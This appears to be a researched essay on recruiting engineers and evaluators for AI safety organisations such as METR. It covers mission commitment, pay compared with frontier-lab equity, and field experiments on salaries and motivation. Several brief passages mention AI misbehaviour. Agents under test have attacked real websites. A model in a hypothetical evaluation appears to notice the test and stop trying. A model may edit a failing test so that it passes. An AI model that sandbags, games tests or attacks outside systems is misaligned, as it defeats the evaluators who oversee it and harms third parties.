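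Whether an engineer in a general post must share the mission was the main issue in a 2022 online debate about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit then known for mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe. One of its defenders had said that MIRI had plenty of money and was desperate for more useful research. Critics asked why it didn't simply hire people. They argued that a company in that position would raise salaries until good candidates applied and pay recruiters to find them. One critic estimated that a specialist search firm would cost at most about $100,000 per hire.

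Before applying, would-be research fellows at MIRI were asked to attend a research workshop, go to several meetings of a local group and publish original ideas on a forum. Critics pointed out that the people MIRI wanted could get jobs paying $500,000 a year without doing any of this. Several said the advert looked like a scam or an invitation to join a cult.

MIRI's defenders replied that money buys good work only when the employer can recognise it. An employer that wants a number to go up can pay people to raise it. But when nobody yet knows how to approach a problem, someone senior has to read each piece of work, check it and decide whether it matters. A new researcher who doesn't believe in the problem could use up a lot of that person's time and produce little. MIRI had also tried training students on a small scale, and one defender called the results disappointing. Another participant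 said that leading academics had frequently refused offers of more than $500,000 a year to work on the problem.

The critics responded to the difficulty of judging research by arguing that companies can't measure most of their employees' work precisely either, and they manage well enough. One person proposed thoroughly checking a random sample of the research and paying according to its quality. This could work quite well against carelessness. If someone cuts corners on 20 pieces of work out of 100, a reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 90% chance of catching at least one. But sampling doesn't help if the reviewer can't tell good work from bad.

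A former MIRI employee who had worked on recruitment attributed the lack of hiring to MIRI's only half-hearted effort, which was mainly due to a shortage of strong managers. If so, MIRI would also have had trouble with recruits who shared its mission but needed direction.

The defenders' argument is convincing for the research MIRI was doing, but it doesn't apply to most general engineering posts, where someone else sets the direction and can usually tell whether the result works. Even the defenders accepted that offering money works when the employer can measure the work. The critics tended to assume that hiring a mathematician to invent a new field was much like hiring a programmer.

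Engineers sometimes have to act without instructions. For example, a researcher might ask the infrastructure engineer to give an AI agent wider internet access so that a test will run. An engineer from an ordinary software company might agree, because helping colleagues is her job. She should refuse, or at least ask questions, because agents under test have attacked real websites. But she could learn this from a short briefing or a written rule. She lacks context, and an engineer who was deeply worried about AI but had never heard of the attacks might make the same mistake.

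### Promotion, departures and control

Someone who had run a small AI safety organisation in Australia and New Zealand described promotion as the main difficulty with hiring people who don't share the mission. The organisation must either limit how far they can rise, which could make relations awkward, or hire only people who could eventually help set strategy. He thought the limit might be acceptable for a specialist such as an accountant, who may be happy to stay in that role. He also worried that once people who don't share the mission had joined the field, another organisation might hire them for a job that didn't suit them.

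Besley and Ghatak suggest that promoting insiders may help a mission-driven organisation preserve its mission, because it needs dedicated leaders. This is a reason to check an engineer's commitment before promoting her to a strategic post, when the organisation has years of evidence about her, but not necessarily before hiring her. Many engineers want to advance by taking on harder technical problems. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research offered its infrastructure lead broad authority over the organisation's technology, a senior job that doesn't require deciding which risks Apollo should study.

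The limit is harder to maintain in a very small organisation. If four people discuss everything over lunch, the engineer will influence the strategy whatever her job title. An employer of that size has a better case for wanting all its staff to be committed to the mission.

Some people worry that an uncommitted engineer will learn valuable skills and then use them to build more capable AI. A communications worker who hoped to move into AI safety had seen people worry that fellowships might train talented people who then went to work for xAI. The worry is reasonable for a fellowship that teaches beginners to run experiments on large models. It applies much less to an engineer with eight years of cloud experience, since an AI lab could already have hired her. A year at METR would teach her something about testing AI agents, but she would already have had most of the skills a lab would want.

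Commitment to AI safety doesn't reliably stop people from joining AI labs, since some people who are very worried about AI take jobs there in the hope of reducing the risk. An employer that wants to avoid training future lab staff would have to ask candidates what they think of the labs, as well as whether they care about AI risk.

The last argument for requiring commitment concerns an organisation's staff as a whole. Twenty uncommitted engineers in an organisation of 35 might change it, though one would not. Besley and Ghatak quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that one way to change an organisation is to recruit professionals whose values suit the change. Recruitment could presumably change an organisation by accident too. Attitudes can also spread among colleagues. Besley and Ghatak (2016), in *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, model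 pairs of workers who produce something only if both make an effort, and whose motivation can change over time through socialisation.

The usual example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit that meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and which spent heavily on talented staff. A participant in the 2022 debate cited it as a warning because Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, believed it had increased the danger from AI. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days, which shows that staff can overrule the people who formally control an organisation.

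It is less clear that a lack of commitment was responsible. Many of those who signed probably believed that OpenAI was good for the world and that the board had put it at risk. They also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. Altman and his investors had far more influence over OpenAI's direction than its infrastructure engineers did. For a nonprofit whose staff have no shares, the danger from a few uncommitted engineers in general posts seems small. It would be larger if most new hires were uncommitted for several years running, but an employer could watch for that without testing every candidate's commitment.

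### What a commitment requirement costs

How many candidates an employer loses depends on which kind of alignment it requires. Suppose 200 available engineers could do the job. Nearly half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey were seriously concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, so requiring that concern might leave about 100. The other numbers in this table are based on guesses that half of the concerned engineers agree with the organisation's strategy and that one engineer in 50 belongs to EA. The last column gives the best remaining candidate's average rank among the 200.

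| Requirement | Engineers left | Best candidate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Top 0.5% |
| Concern | 100 | Top 1% |
| Concern and agreement with the strategy | 50 | Top 2% |
| Membership of EA | 4 | Top 20% |

Requiring concern about AI risk makes the best available candidate only slightly weaker here, because the best of 100 engineers is nearly as good as the best of 200. Requiring EA membership makes a much larger difference. The real losses would be smaller, since no employer can reliably identify the best candidate and she might refuse the job. They would be larger if very able engineers were unusually sceptical about AI risk, but nobody seems to know whether they are.

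A committed workforce may also resist change. In Besley and Ghatak's model, an ordinary company adopts any change that increases its profits, but an employer with motivated staff has to consider whether the change will discourage them. If a new approach makes success worth $10,000 more to the employer but $15,000 less to the staff, the employer is better off keeping the old one. An AI safety organisation could face this problem often, because its methods go out of date quickly. METR became well known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, and that test is now almost too easy for new models. An engineer who joined because she believed in the old measure might be slower to give it up than one who just wanted to build good software.

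Staff who all hold similar views may make the same mistakes. If everyone on a team expects models to be deceptive, nobody may think to ask whether a suspicious result came from a bug. Outsiders may then trust the team's findings less. METR has so far avoided a reputation for being one-sided. It says in its advert for an evaluator, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, that it is known both for one of the most positive results on AI capabilities and for the most negative, a study in which AI tools made programmers slower. That suggests committed people can publish results that don't suit them, though METR chose the examples itself.

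The requirement also rewards applicants for saying they share the mission. BlueDot says that employers regard its 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation. But an engineer with no interest in AI risk would spend 30 hours on a free course if it improved her chances of getting a job paying more than $285,000. The course would show motivation only if uncommitted people thought it was not worth taking. It is better evidence that an applicant knows the context, because people who complete it have at least met the main ideas.

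Past sacrifices are harder to fake, so a candidate who took a large pay cut for earlier work on AI risk probably cares about it. But most outside engineers have never had the chance to do so, and someone who supports a family may care just as much but be unable to afford a pay cut.

Requiring engineers to care about AI risk can make selection worse. If two candidates have little interest in it, and one admits this while the other has learned what to say, the interviewer will reject the honest one and hire the other. The organisation may then rely on that person to report honestly whether a test went wrong.

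### An infrastructure engineer and an evaluator

The arguments for requiring commitment to the mission apply very differently to METR's cloud engineer and its evaluator. Both need strong software skills, and their advertised salaries start at about $286,000. But the evaluator also writes up conclusions for regulators and AI companies, and METR wants her to have "great takes on what matters for risk".

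| Reason to require commitment | Infrastructure engineer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Less supervision | Weak: colleagues notice when systems fail | Strong: nobody may notice a missing test |
| Better choices without instructions | Weak: rules and a briefing cover most cases | Strong: judging unclear results is the job |
| Promotion to strategic posts | Weak: she can advance as a technical specialist | Fairly strong: she already helps decide what matters |
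| Leaving with useful skills | Weak: she had most of them before | Moderate: she learns how to get the most out of new models |
| Changing the organisation's aims | Weak, unless there are many like her | Moderate: her reports shape what the organisation tells the world |

An employer hiring the infrastructure engineer has little reason to ask that she care about AI risk, and no reason to ask that she agree with its strategy or belong to EA. It should teach her enough context to keep AI agents contained. It must also be able to trust her, since she manages colleagues' access to sensitive systems. Trust matters even more in a security post. METR's mission depends on a high degree of trust from labs, governments and the public, according to its job advert *Platform Engineer, Application Security*.

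An engineer can be trustworthy without being committed to the mission. Banks give engineers access to customers' accounts without asking how committed they are to banking. Instead, the banks check references, limit what each engineer can access and keep records of who did what. Strong commitment could even be a risk, because an engineer who cared deeply about the mission might leak a lab's confidential data if she became convinced that the lab was about to release a dangerous model.

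The evaluator's work is harder to check. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in 97 of 100 runs, and in the other three it seems to have noticed the test and stopped trying. The report is due tomorrow, and someone at the lab says the three runs are probably noise. An evaluator who doesn't care much could report that the model failed without investigating further. Her manager might check the 100 runs and find no scoring errors, but wouldn't notice that she should have run another test.

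An employer is therefore right to want concern from an evaluator, meaning that she cares whether the answer is correct and understands what could happen if it isn't. She also needs context, but she could learn much of it in her first months while someone else signs off her conclusions. She doesn't need to believe that current models are dangerous. A team might be better with one careful member who doubts it, because she would look for innocent explanations that her colleagues had missed.

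METR's requirements for its evaluators are narrower than this. Its advert lists software engineering, speed and close attention to detail as essential skills, and research taste and strong writing as nice to have. METR calls itself mission-driven but doesn't list commitment to the mission as a requirement. Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) describes the ideal candidate for a similar post as someone who loves rigorously testing frontier models. An engineer could love testing models because she enjoys finding faults in complicated systems, and that might keep her working on those three odd runs as effectively as fear of a catastrophe would.

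Instead of asking candidates what they believe, both employers could test for this by giving each candidate two sets of test records, one that looks alarming but has a harmless cause and one that looks dull but contains a real warning sign. A candidate who has only learned the right vocabulary would probably raise the alarm about the harmless set.

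## Pay, and whether more of it brings the right people

If an employer decides that its infrastructure engineer needn't care about AI risk, it has to give her another reason to take the job, most obviously money. AI safety organisations now advertise salaries that few charities could match. Readers can easily misjudge how these compare with pay at AI companies, though, because most adverts give only the *base salary*, the fixed sum an employee earns each year. *Total compensation* also includes bonuses, benefits and *equity*, meaning shares in the company or rights to receive them. At a frontier lab, the equity can be worth more than the salary.

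### What employers advertise

The table compares recent adverts for engineers and researchers. The OpenAI figures come from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. OpenAI wanted someone to study the risks of AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Mechanize, a San Francisco AI start-up, advertised in Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, an essay it sponsored.

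| Employer | Post | Advertised pay | What comes on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, August 2026 | Evaluator | $286,000–$503,000 | Benefits, no equity |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Safety researcher | $295,000–$445,000 | Probably equity |
| Mechanize, November 2026 | Software engineer | $300,000–$400,000 | Bonuses |
| Google, 2025 | Senior software engineer | $166,000–$244,000 | Bonus and equity |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Technical staff | £65,000–£145,000, including allowances | Civil service pension |

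METR's pay range starts slightly below OpenAI's and ends well above it, so someone who saw only these two adverts might think the nonprofit paid better. IBTimes UK doesn't mention equity, but a participant in the online discussion *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* had heard that even safety staff at the labs received it, and thought job listings at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind confirmed this.

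Google's base salary is the lowest of the American figures because senior engineers there receive much of their pay in shares. Estimates of their total pay are rough. TechSpot's *Tech hiring evolves as candidates ask for AI compute alongside pay and* describes an illustration in which Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor, used a figure of $375,000 for a senior engineer. If that is roughly right, an engineer at a large technology firm without an offer from a frontier lab might lose little pay by moving to METR, and could gain.

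Some candidates now ask about computing power as well as pay. Tunguz estimated that giving the same engineer $100,000 worth of AI use a year would raise the cost of employing her by about a fifth. METR can offer some of this, because AI companies give it free computing credits, but it can't offer everyday use of a lab's best unreleased models.

The AI Security Institute pays much less. Its technical packages combine a civil service salary with an allowance for scarce skills, and the highest in the table is worth a little under $200,000, well below the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic's safety fellowship pays $3,850 a week, according to IBTimes UK, which would be about $200,000 over a full year. A fellow could earn more per week than one of the institute's most senior technical staff. Living costs and health insurance in California explain part of the difference, but an engineer comparing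 offers will still notice it.

Pay in AI research varies far more than any of these adverts suggest. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures ranging from $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a few stars. It puts a typical frontier-lab researcher at about $1 million, based on Levels.fyi pay data for mid-level researchers at OpenAI.

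Epoch AI argues that such differences in pay don't require the best-paid people to be hugely better than their colleagues. A small improvement to a model can reach nearly a billion users, and a lab with limited computing power can't replace one excellent judge of experiments with two fairly good ones. A lab may therefore pay a great deal for a slight advantage. So a nonprofit that pays half as much as a lab isn't necessarily hiring engineers who are half as good. The argument applies less to engineers who maintain computing clusters, because an employer can often replace one very good one with two who are competent.

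### How METR's offers changed

Nonprofit pay was lower a few years ago. For a pay review at MATS, a staff member collected the salaries that American AI safety and effective altruist nonprofits had declared on their tax returns for 2019 to 2023. The most common figure in 2023 was about $178,000. Nonprofits have to declare pay only for their leaders and some of their best-paid employees, so a junior engineer probably earned less. Organisations of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, paid very different amounts for equivalent roles, most likely because some had more money.

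METR's adverts show how quickly one employer's offers rose after that. The first advert in the table below and the one for a senior software engineer are undated, but METR's technical team had about 12 people when it published the first, and METR had about 20 staff when it published the other. By May 2024, it was advertising for research engineers and research scientists. The last two rows come from a researcher post advertised in March 2026 and a later listing of the same post, titled *Member of Technical Staff*.

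| When | Post | Advertised range |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, about 12 technical staff | Research engineer or scientist | $158,000–$276,000 |
| By May 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–$365,000 |
| By May 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–$420,000 |
| Undated, about 20 staff | Senior software engineer | $240,558–$318,138 |
| March 2026 | Researcher | $250,000–$450,000 |
| By June 2026 | Researcher, mainly running evaluations | $285,548–$503,116 |

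The last two rows are the closest to a fair comparison. Within a few months, the bottom of the range rose by 14% and the top by 12%. Even these posts differ a little, because by June METR was mainly hiring people to run evaluations, which takes more software engineering and less research science. METR describes the March range as base salary and says it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more.

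Over two years, the bottom of METR's advertised pay range rose much faster than the top. The minimum for a research engineer was $180,000 in 2024. In the June 2026 listing, the minimum was 59% higher and the maximum 20% higher. METR may have decided to pay less experienced people more, or it may have stopped trying to hire them. The second explanation would fit the shortage of supervisors that other employers described to MATS, but the adverts don't show which is right.

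In 2024 METR also offered engineers about 15% more than scientists at both ends of the salary range, so it evidently didn't regard engineering as a junior form of research.

### What an engineer gives up

Engineers who could work at a frontier lab give up the most pay by joining a safety organisation. A participant in the discussion of risk evaluators put pay for mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it equity. The midpoint is $850,000, or roughly $283,000 in cash and $567,000 in equity, compared with about $394,000 for the midpoint of METR's range for the evaluator.

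| | METR | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $394,000 | $283,000 |
| Equity | None | $567,000 |
| Total | $394,000 | $850,000 |

An engineer who chooses METR over the lab gives up about $456,000 a year before tax, counting the lab's shares at their stated value. She receives $111,000 more in cash, so she doesn't have to accept a lower standard of living, but she gives up the chance of becoming wealthy. METR would be the better offer financially only if the shares turned out to be worth less than a fifth of their stated value. If they doubled in value instead, she would have given up more than $1 million for each year at METR.

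She would give up about $565,000 a year at the bottom of METR's range and about $347,000 at the top. METR also matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which narrows the difference slightly. The lab figure is one person's estimate from 2024 and could easily be too low for 2026. If we use Epoch AI's figure of $1 million instead, an engineer in the middle of METR's range would give up about $606,000 a year.

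Shares in a private company are harder to spend than a salary because employees can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. An engineer with a mortgage might reasonably value them at less than their official price. The difficulty of selling shares became a weaker reason to prefer a nonprofit in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic applied to list its shares, which had previously had no public market, on the Nasdaq stock exchange (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*). By 20 November it had completed what Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls a blockbuster listing.

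The listing could also help nonprofits recruit. Someone who has worked at Anthropic for four years may now be able to sell enough shares to pay off her house, and might then be willing to work for $394,000. For a newly hired engineer without that financial security, the listing only makes the lab's offer easier to turn into cash. METR might therefore find it easier to attract experienced lab staff but harder to attract people choosing their first job in AI.

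### Why nonprofits can't offer equity

A start-up can pay its staff in shares, which are a claim on its future profits. They cost it little today and may be worth a great deal later. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and an American charity may not distribute its surplus to the people who run it, so it has nothing comparable to offer. Redwood said in 2021 that its pay packages were usually entirely salary for this reason. A nonprofit could pay a cash bonus for good work, but it would have to find the money in that year's budget.

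Goodfire and other for-profit safety companies can offer equity, which may attract engineers who want to work on safety and also become rich. But those engineers have to believe the company will become valuable, which is less obvious for a small safety company than for Anthropic.

Equity creates a conflict of interest for people who assess AI risks. Suppose an evaluator at a lab has received four years of shares at the rate in the example, worth about $2.3 million. She finds that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If her report delays the release and the share price drops by 10%, she loses about $227,000, or most of a year's cash salary. Even if she is honest, she may find reasons to run another test before telling anyone.

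*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes that labs pay such people in cash. One objection is that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it loses a lot of money by doing so, and an evaluator with no shares can't show her sincerity this way. A defender of the post replied that a company should act on the risk, not on how much the evaluator lost by reporting it. That is right in principle, but the objector doubted that companies behave so well. He still favoured cash, because he thought shares might corrupt some evaluators.

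Cost was another objection. Replacing the equity of 1,000 employees with cash would cost an extra $600 million a year on the commenter's figures. But a lab would need to do this only for the people who judge risks, which would cost about $28 million if there were 50 of them. The practical difficulty is deciding who they are. An infrastructure engineer who builds the test environment can affect the result without writing a report, and the company's leaders can ignore a report whoever wrote it. People would also find it harder to move between evaluation and other teams if their pay changed each time.

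Cash doesn't remove the conflict entirely, since a lab can still dismiss an evaluator it dislikes. An outside organisation offers more protection. METR says it tries to avoid conflicts of interest and discloses any remaining ones in its reports. It takes free computing from frontier labs but no money from them or their staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. This rule now costs METR more in potential donations, because some Anthropic employees have made money from the listing.

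Hiring those employees can bring the conflict back. Someone who moves from Anthropic to METR may keep shares worth more than several years of her new salary, and then be asked to assess Anthropic's next model. She could sell the shares, or METR could keep her off that assessment, though with a staff of 35 it has few people to replace her. An engineer from a hospital or a bank is much less likely to hold a large stake in a lab, but METR still has to ask her, because anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares.

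### Redwood's dilemma

If money is all that keeps a good outside engineer away, a nonprofit with enough of it can pay more. Redwood wanted to do this in 2021 but said there were complexities, which it didn't list. One is probably the worry that higher pay attracts people who don't care about the mission, which came up repeatedly in the 2022 debate about hiring for money.

Higher pay could lower the share of committed applicants in two ways, which call for different responses. It might attract more indifferent people while the committed ones keep applying. As an invented example, suppose a nonprofit offering modest pay receives 40 applications from capable engineers, 30 of them committed. At market pay it receives 120, 45 of them committed. The committed share has halved from 75% to about 38%, but the employer has more committed candidates to choose from. The lower share is a problem only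 if the employer needs commitment and can't recognise it. For most general engineering posts, the employer doesn't need much. For the rest, Besley and Ghatak's model doesn't cover the difficulty of recognising commitment, because it assumes that employers can see who is motivated.

Alternatively, high pay might drive committed people away. An engineer who would have joined a modest charity could take a salary of $500,000 as a sign that the organisation was really an arm of the AI industry. If market pay brought 120 applications but only 20 came from committed engineers, even an employer that could tell exactly which applicants were committed would be worse off filling its evaluator's post.

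### What field experiments have found

Economists have tested both possibilities by randomly changing what employers offered or said about a job. None of the experiments below involved AI safety, but random assignment makes it possible to separate the effect of pay from the effects of other differences between employers.

The most reassuring result comes from a Mexican government programme that recruited about 350 people in 2011 to do community development in some of the country's poorest municipalities. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes the experiment. The programme randomly assigned each of 106 recruitment sites a monthly salary of either 3,750 pesos or a third more, 5,000. Applicants took intelligence and personality tests and answered a standard questionnaire about their motivation for public service.

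The higher salary brought more applicants, and they scored better on the intelligence tests. They showed no sign of being less motivated. People who were offered the job were also more likely to accept it. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated an elasticity of labour supply of around 2, which means raising pay by 10% increased the number of people willing to do the job by about 20%.

An experiment in Uganda found the harm that Redwood had reason to fear. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studied the development nonprofit BRAC as it recruited health promoters in 315 villages. The job was new there, so nobody knew what it paid. Recruiters gave a low, medium or high figure for likely earnings, depending on the village. All three figures were amounts that promoters could earn, and the actual pay scheme was the same everywhere.

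The higher figures attracted more applicants and made the posts easier to fill. But people who heard them thought the job did less good for the community, and those who most wanted to help others became less likely to apply. BRAC therefore lost some of its best potential staff, since the most socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better.

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, found something in between when they studied recruitment for a new health job that Zambia's government created in 2010. The government recruited in 48 districts, with posters that emphasised building a career in some districts and serving the community in others. The job, salary and prospects were identical, so the experiment tested the effect of appealing to ambition, not the effect of pay.

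On average, the career posters attracted applicants who cared less about helping others. That average would mislead an employer, though, because the difference came from the less able applicants, whom the government mostly didn't hire. The strongest candidates the career posters attracted were more talented than those from the community posters, and just as committed. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in the areas they served was 25% lower.

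In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people for short jobs on two online marketplaces. She told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility, then observed how much each worker wanted to be paid. In the most striking result, workers who had read the message bid 44% less on average for the same job. The best performers responded most strongly, which should interest an employer worried that its mission attracts only weak candidates.

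### Why the results differ

People in Uganda had little else to judge the job by, so they inferred from the pay what kind of job it was. Applicants in Mexico already knew roughly what a government development worker did, so a higher salary may not have changed their opinion of the work. This suggests that higher pay is most likely to put off committed people when they know nothing about the employer.

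The difference may also come partly from how motivation was measured. The Mexican applicants answered questions about their motivation while applying for a job, so they had good reason to appear public-spirited. If those drawn by higher pay exaggerated more, their answers would have hidden a fall in motivation. Deserranno could also track how long people stayed and how well they worked, which is harder to fake.

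Selection matters as well. The career posters in Zambia did no harm because the recruiters could identify able candidates and had enough of them to choose from. A small nonprofit that judges commitment from a ten-minute conversation can't count on doing the same.

The Ugandan result is probably least relevant to engineers when the employer is well known. Somebody who has read about METR's work on the Hugging Face attack doesn't need to infer from the salary what METR does. An organisation with four staff is in a position more like BRAC's. If it advertises $450,000 and says little else, a committed engineer may wonder about its motives. It could easily avoid this by explaining in the advert who funds the work and why the salary is so high.

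The numbers apply less well here than the mechanisms. The Mexican workers were choosing between ordinary local jobs, while a machine-learning engineer may have an offer from a lab for twice the pay. The Mexican elasticity would predict nearly a quarter more willing engineers from METR's pay increase of about 12% in early 2026, but an increase of that size might persuade almost nobody who has such an offer. It might persuade more engineers at banks, whose salaries are already close to METR's or below it.

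Burbano's 44% is even harder to transfer. It would imply that an engineer with the lab's $850,000 offer would accept $476,000 from an employer with a good mission, which is within METR's range. But giving up $374,000 every year is a much larger sacrifice than giving up part of the fee for a short online job. The lab also has a mission to advertise. Anthropic tells investors that its public benefit purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An engineer who believes this can feel that her work is worthwhile without taking a pay cut.

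A larger safety organisation, such as METR, could run its own experiment. California requires most employers to state a pay range, so METR couldn't hide its salaries from half of the applicants, but it could randomly vary whether the advert opens with the salary and the technical problems or with the risks METR hopes to reduce. METR already gives candidates work tests, so it could compare the ability of the two groups as well as their numbers. Learning which group did better in the job would take much longer, because METR would hire only a few people a year.

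### METR's unfilled posts

In August 2026 METR was offering up to about $503,000, yet Beth Barnes told Business Insider that it was still short of people, not money. 金融界 reports that she ideally wanted a team many times larger. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage already limited the questions they could study, particularly about how models reason internally, and that he would be happy to see the field grow tenfold.

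This is good evidence that a high salary alone doesn't attract enough experienced evaluators, but weaker evidence about general engineers. The $503,000 was the top of a range, and few candidates would have qualified for it. METR also wants its technical staff in Berkeley three to five days a week, which rules out many engineers at any salary.

METR was also managing to hire. It had about 30 people in April, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and about 35 when Barnes was interviewed about four months later, according to Business Standard. Both figures are approximate, but they suggest that METR was growing quickly, and Barnes complained that the work was growing faster.

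METR may still not have been paying enough. Chris Painter, its president, said that its pay was close to the companies' but came without shares, which are most of what a lab offers. He thought more lab employees might join if the industry had clear rules, and that the field could then grow very quickly. That implies that the right people already exist but work elsewhere. But Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff the auditing bodies lawmakers have proposed, and that training more may take longer than many expect. If she is right, higher pay at METR will mostly draw evaluators away from other safety organisations, and the AI Security Institute has the most to lose because its salaries are much lower.

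Matching the labs would also cost more than the new salaries. Suppose METR raised pay by $100,000 and this brought in five more engineers at $494,000 each. Their salaries would total about $2.5 million a year. If METR gave its 35 existing staff the same rise, to avoid paying newcomers more for the same work, that would add $3.5 million a year. Each additional engineer would then cost about $1.2 million a year, more than twice her salary. METR might still think this worthwhile, with $71 million in new commitments. But paying its 35 existing staff $850,000 each would use up that sum in less than two and a half years, even if it hired no one new.

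METR could learn whether pay was the obstacle by looking at where it loses people. If strong candidates pass its tests and then choose a lab, it should ask them how much more METR would have had to offer. If very few pass, a higher salary will help only by attracting different applicants. METR would then need to know whether the salary had put off the engineers who never applied, or whether they hadn't heard of the job. METR hasn't published how many people apply, pass or turn it down, so outsiders can't tell which of these problems Barnes meant by a shortage of talent.

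## What happens after outsiders are hired

An employer can't tell from an interview how much help an outside engineer will need or whether she will stay, but can find out once she starts work. Employers mostly publish headcounts and job adverts, which show growth but not how individual hires turned out. Most accounts of what newcomers come to believe are recollections by people who have since left.

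### Employers that have outgrown the community

Anthropic is the largest case. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that it grew from 85 employees to 300 in one of its early years. It had about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. It therefore added about 4,360 people in 21 months, nearly four times as many as Stephen McAleese counted in the whole AI safety field in 2025. Most of them can't have come from AI safety jobs, though some may have come from the wider EA movement.

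Financial Express reports that about 56% of Anthropic's staff were technical, down from 61% a year earlier. That suggests roughly 3,000 technical employees. Only a small minority do safety work, even if Glass.ai's figure of 119 was far too low. Anthropic's growth is therefore good evidence that a company with a safety mission can recruit thousands of engineers from the general market, but it is much weaker evidence of how well those engineers do on a safety team.

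Anthropic tries to select for commitment. In culture interviews, it asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relays reports by Axios and Fortune. One anonymous candidate wrote online that they would not be happy, though nobody has verified the account. The question is harder to answer well than "Do you care about AI safety?" because it mentions a specific financial loss, but candidates can still rehearse an answer.

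Anthropic's study of its own workforce found that hiring managers increasingly assess applicants on "their judgment and commitment" instead of specialist skills, according to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. "Commitment" could mean commitment to the mission or just to the job. Managers also look more often for experience with AI tools, which engineers can gain without any contact with EA. They mentioned it in about 5% of assessments for technical roles in 2024 and three times as often by 2026, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

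Newcomers to Anthropic who didn't share its mission would have little formal power to change it. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that the founders together hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. Employees' special shares carry votes on certain other questions, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so an engineer who joined for the money and pledged nothing would have hardly any say. A nonprofit with four staff has no share structure like this to protect its mission.

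The infrastructure contractors METR made permanent are a smaller but more relevant case. Keeping them is a favourable result, though METR hasn't said how many others it tried and didn't keep. The AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, may well employ more outside engineers than METR, but its headcount doesn't show how it recruited them.

Even for-profit firms sometimes reach candidates through EA. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists a *Machine Learning Engineer* job at Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company whose work includes attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. The job pays $160,000 to $257,000 and includes adversarial testing, monitoring and distributed infrastructure. The listing doesn't mention knowledge of AI safety, but this means little because an AI model wrote the summary. AE Studio, also a for-profit firm, had two data science posts on the same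 board. The board takes most of its listings from two careers organisations, 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, so an engineer who found Gray Swan there might not be an outsider. An employer that wants to know how its outside hires perform has to ask each of them how they first heard of the job.

### Learning the field at work

FAR.AI describes its help for new engineers in more detail than most employers. Besides code review and pair programming, it gives them time to study and pays for them to attend conferences. It puts technical staff into small research groups that stay together when projects change, so engineers can learn from the same few colleagues for a long time. Engineers also help write up results, which usually requires them to learn the purpose of each experiment.

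Answering newcomers' questions takes colleagues' time. If a newcomer asks six questions a day and each takes ten minutes to answer, she uses five hours of colleagues' time a week, or 130 hours over six months. That is a little over three working weeks, which seems a small amount of time for an engineer who stays several years. But if an organisation of 35 hires ten such people at once, they use 50 hours a week, more than one full-time employee works, and most of the questions will go to the few people who know the answers.

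Fast growth creates a further problem, because newcomers end up learning from each other. The share of staff who are new is at least:

share who are new = 1 − (staff at the start ÷ staff now)

Anthropic grew from 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300, so even if nobody left, about 82% of its staff have joined since then. The same calculation gives about 14% for METR, which grew from about 30 people to 35 between April and August 2026. A new engineer at METR can ask almost anyone why the organisation stopped trusting an old test, but most of a new engineer's colleagues at Anthropic probably arrived after 2024 too.

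In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). Respondents took many questions to Claude that they used to ask colleagues, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, and some reported fewer opportunities for mentoring. One was sad that junior people came to them with questions less often.

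Being able to ask an AI model questions probably makes an outside engineer's first months easier. She can ask what "sandbagging" means (deliberately underperforming on a test) without worrying that everyone else knows. But when she asks colleagues instead, they can learn what she misunderstands. If she asks an experienced evaluator how to make a failing test pass, he may notice that she thinks a failing test is always a software fault, whereas a model may just fix the test. Employers could still catch some of these misunderstandings by having newcomers explain a recent result to a colleague every week or two, which takes less time than answering every question.

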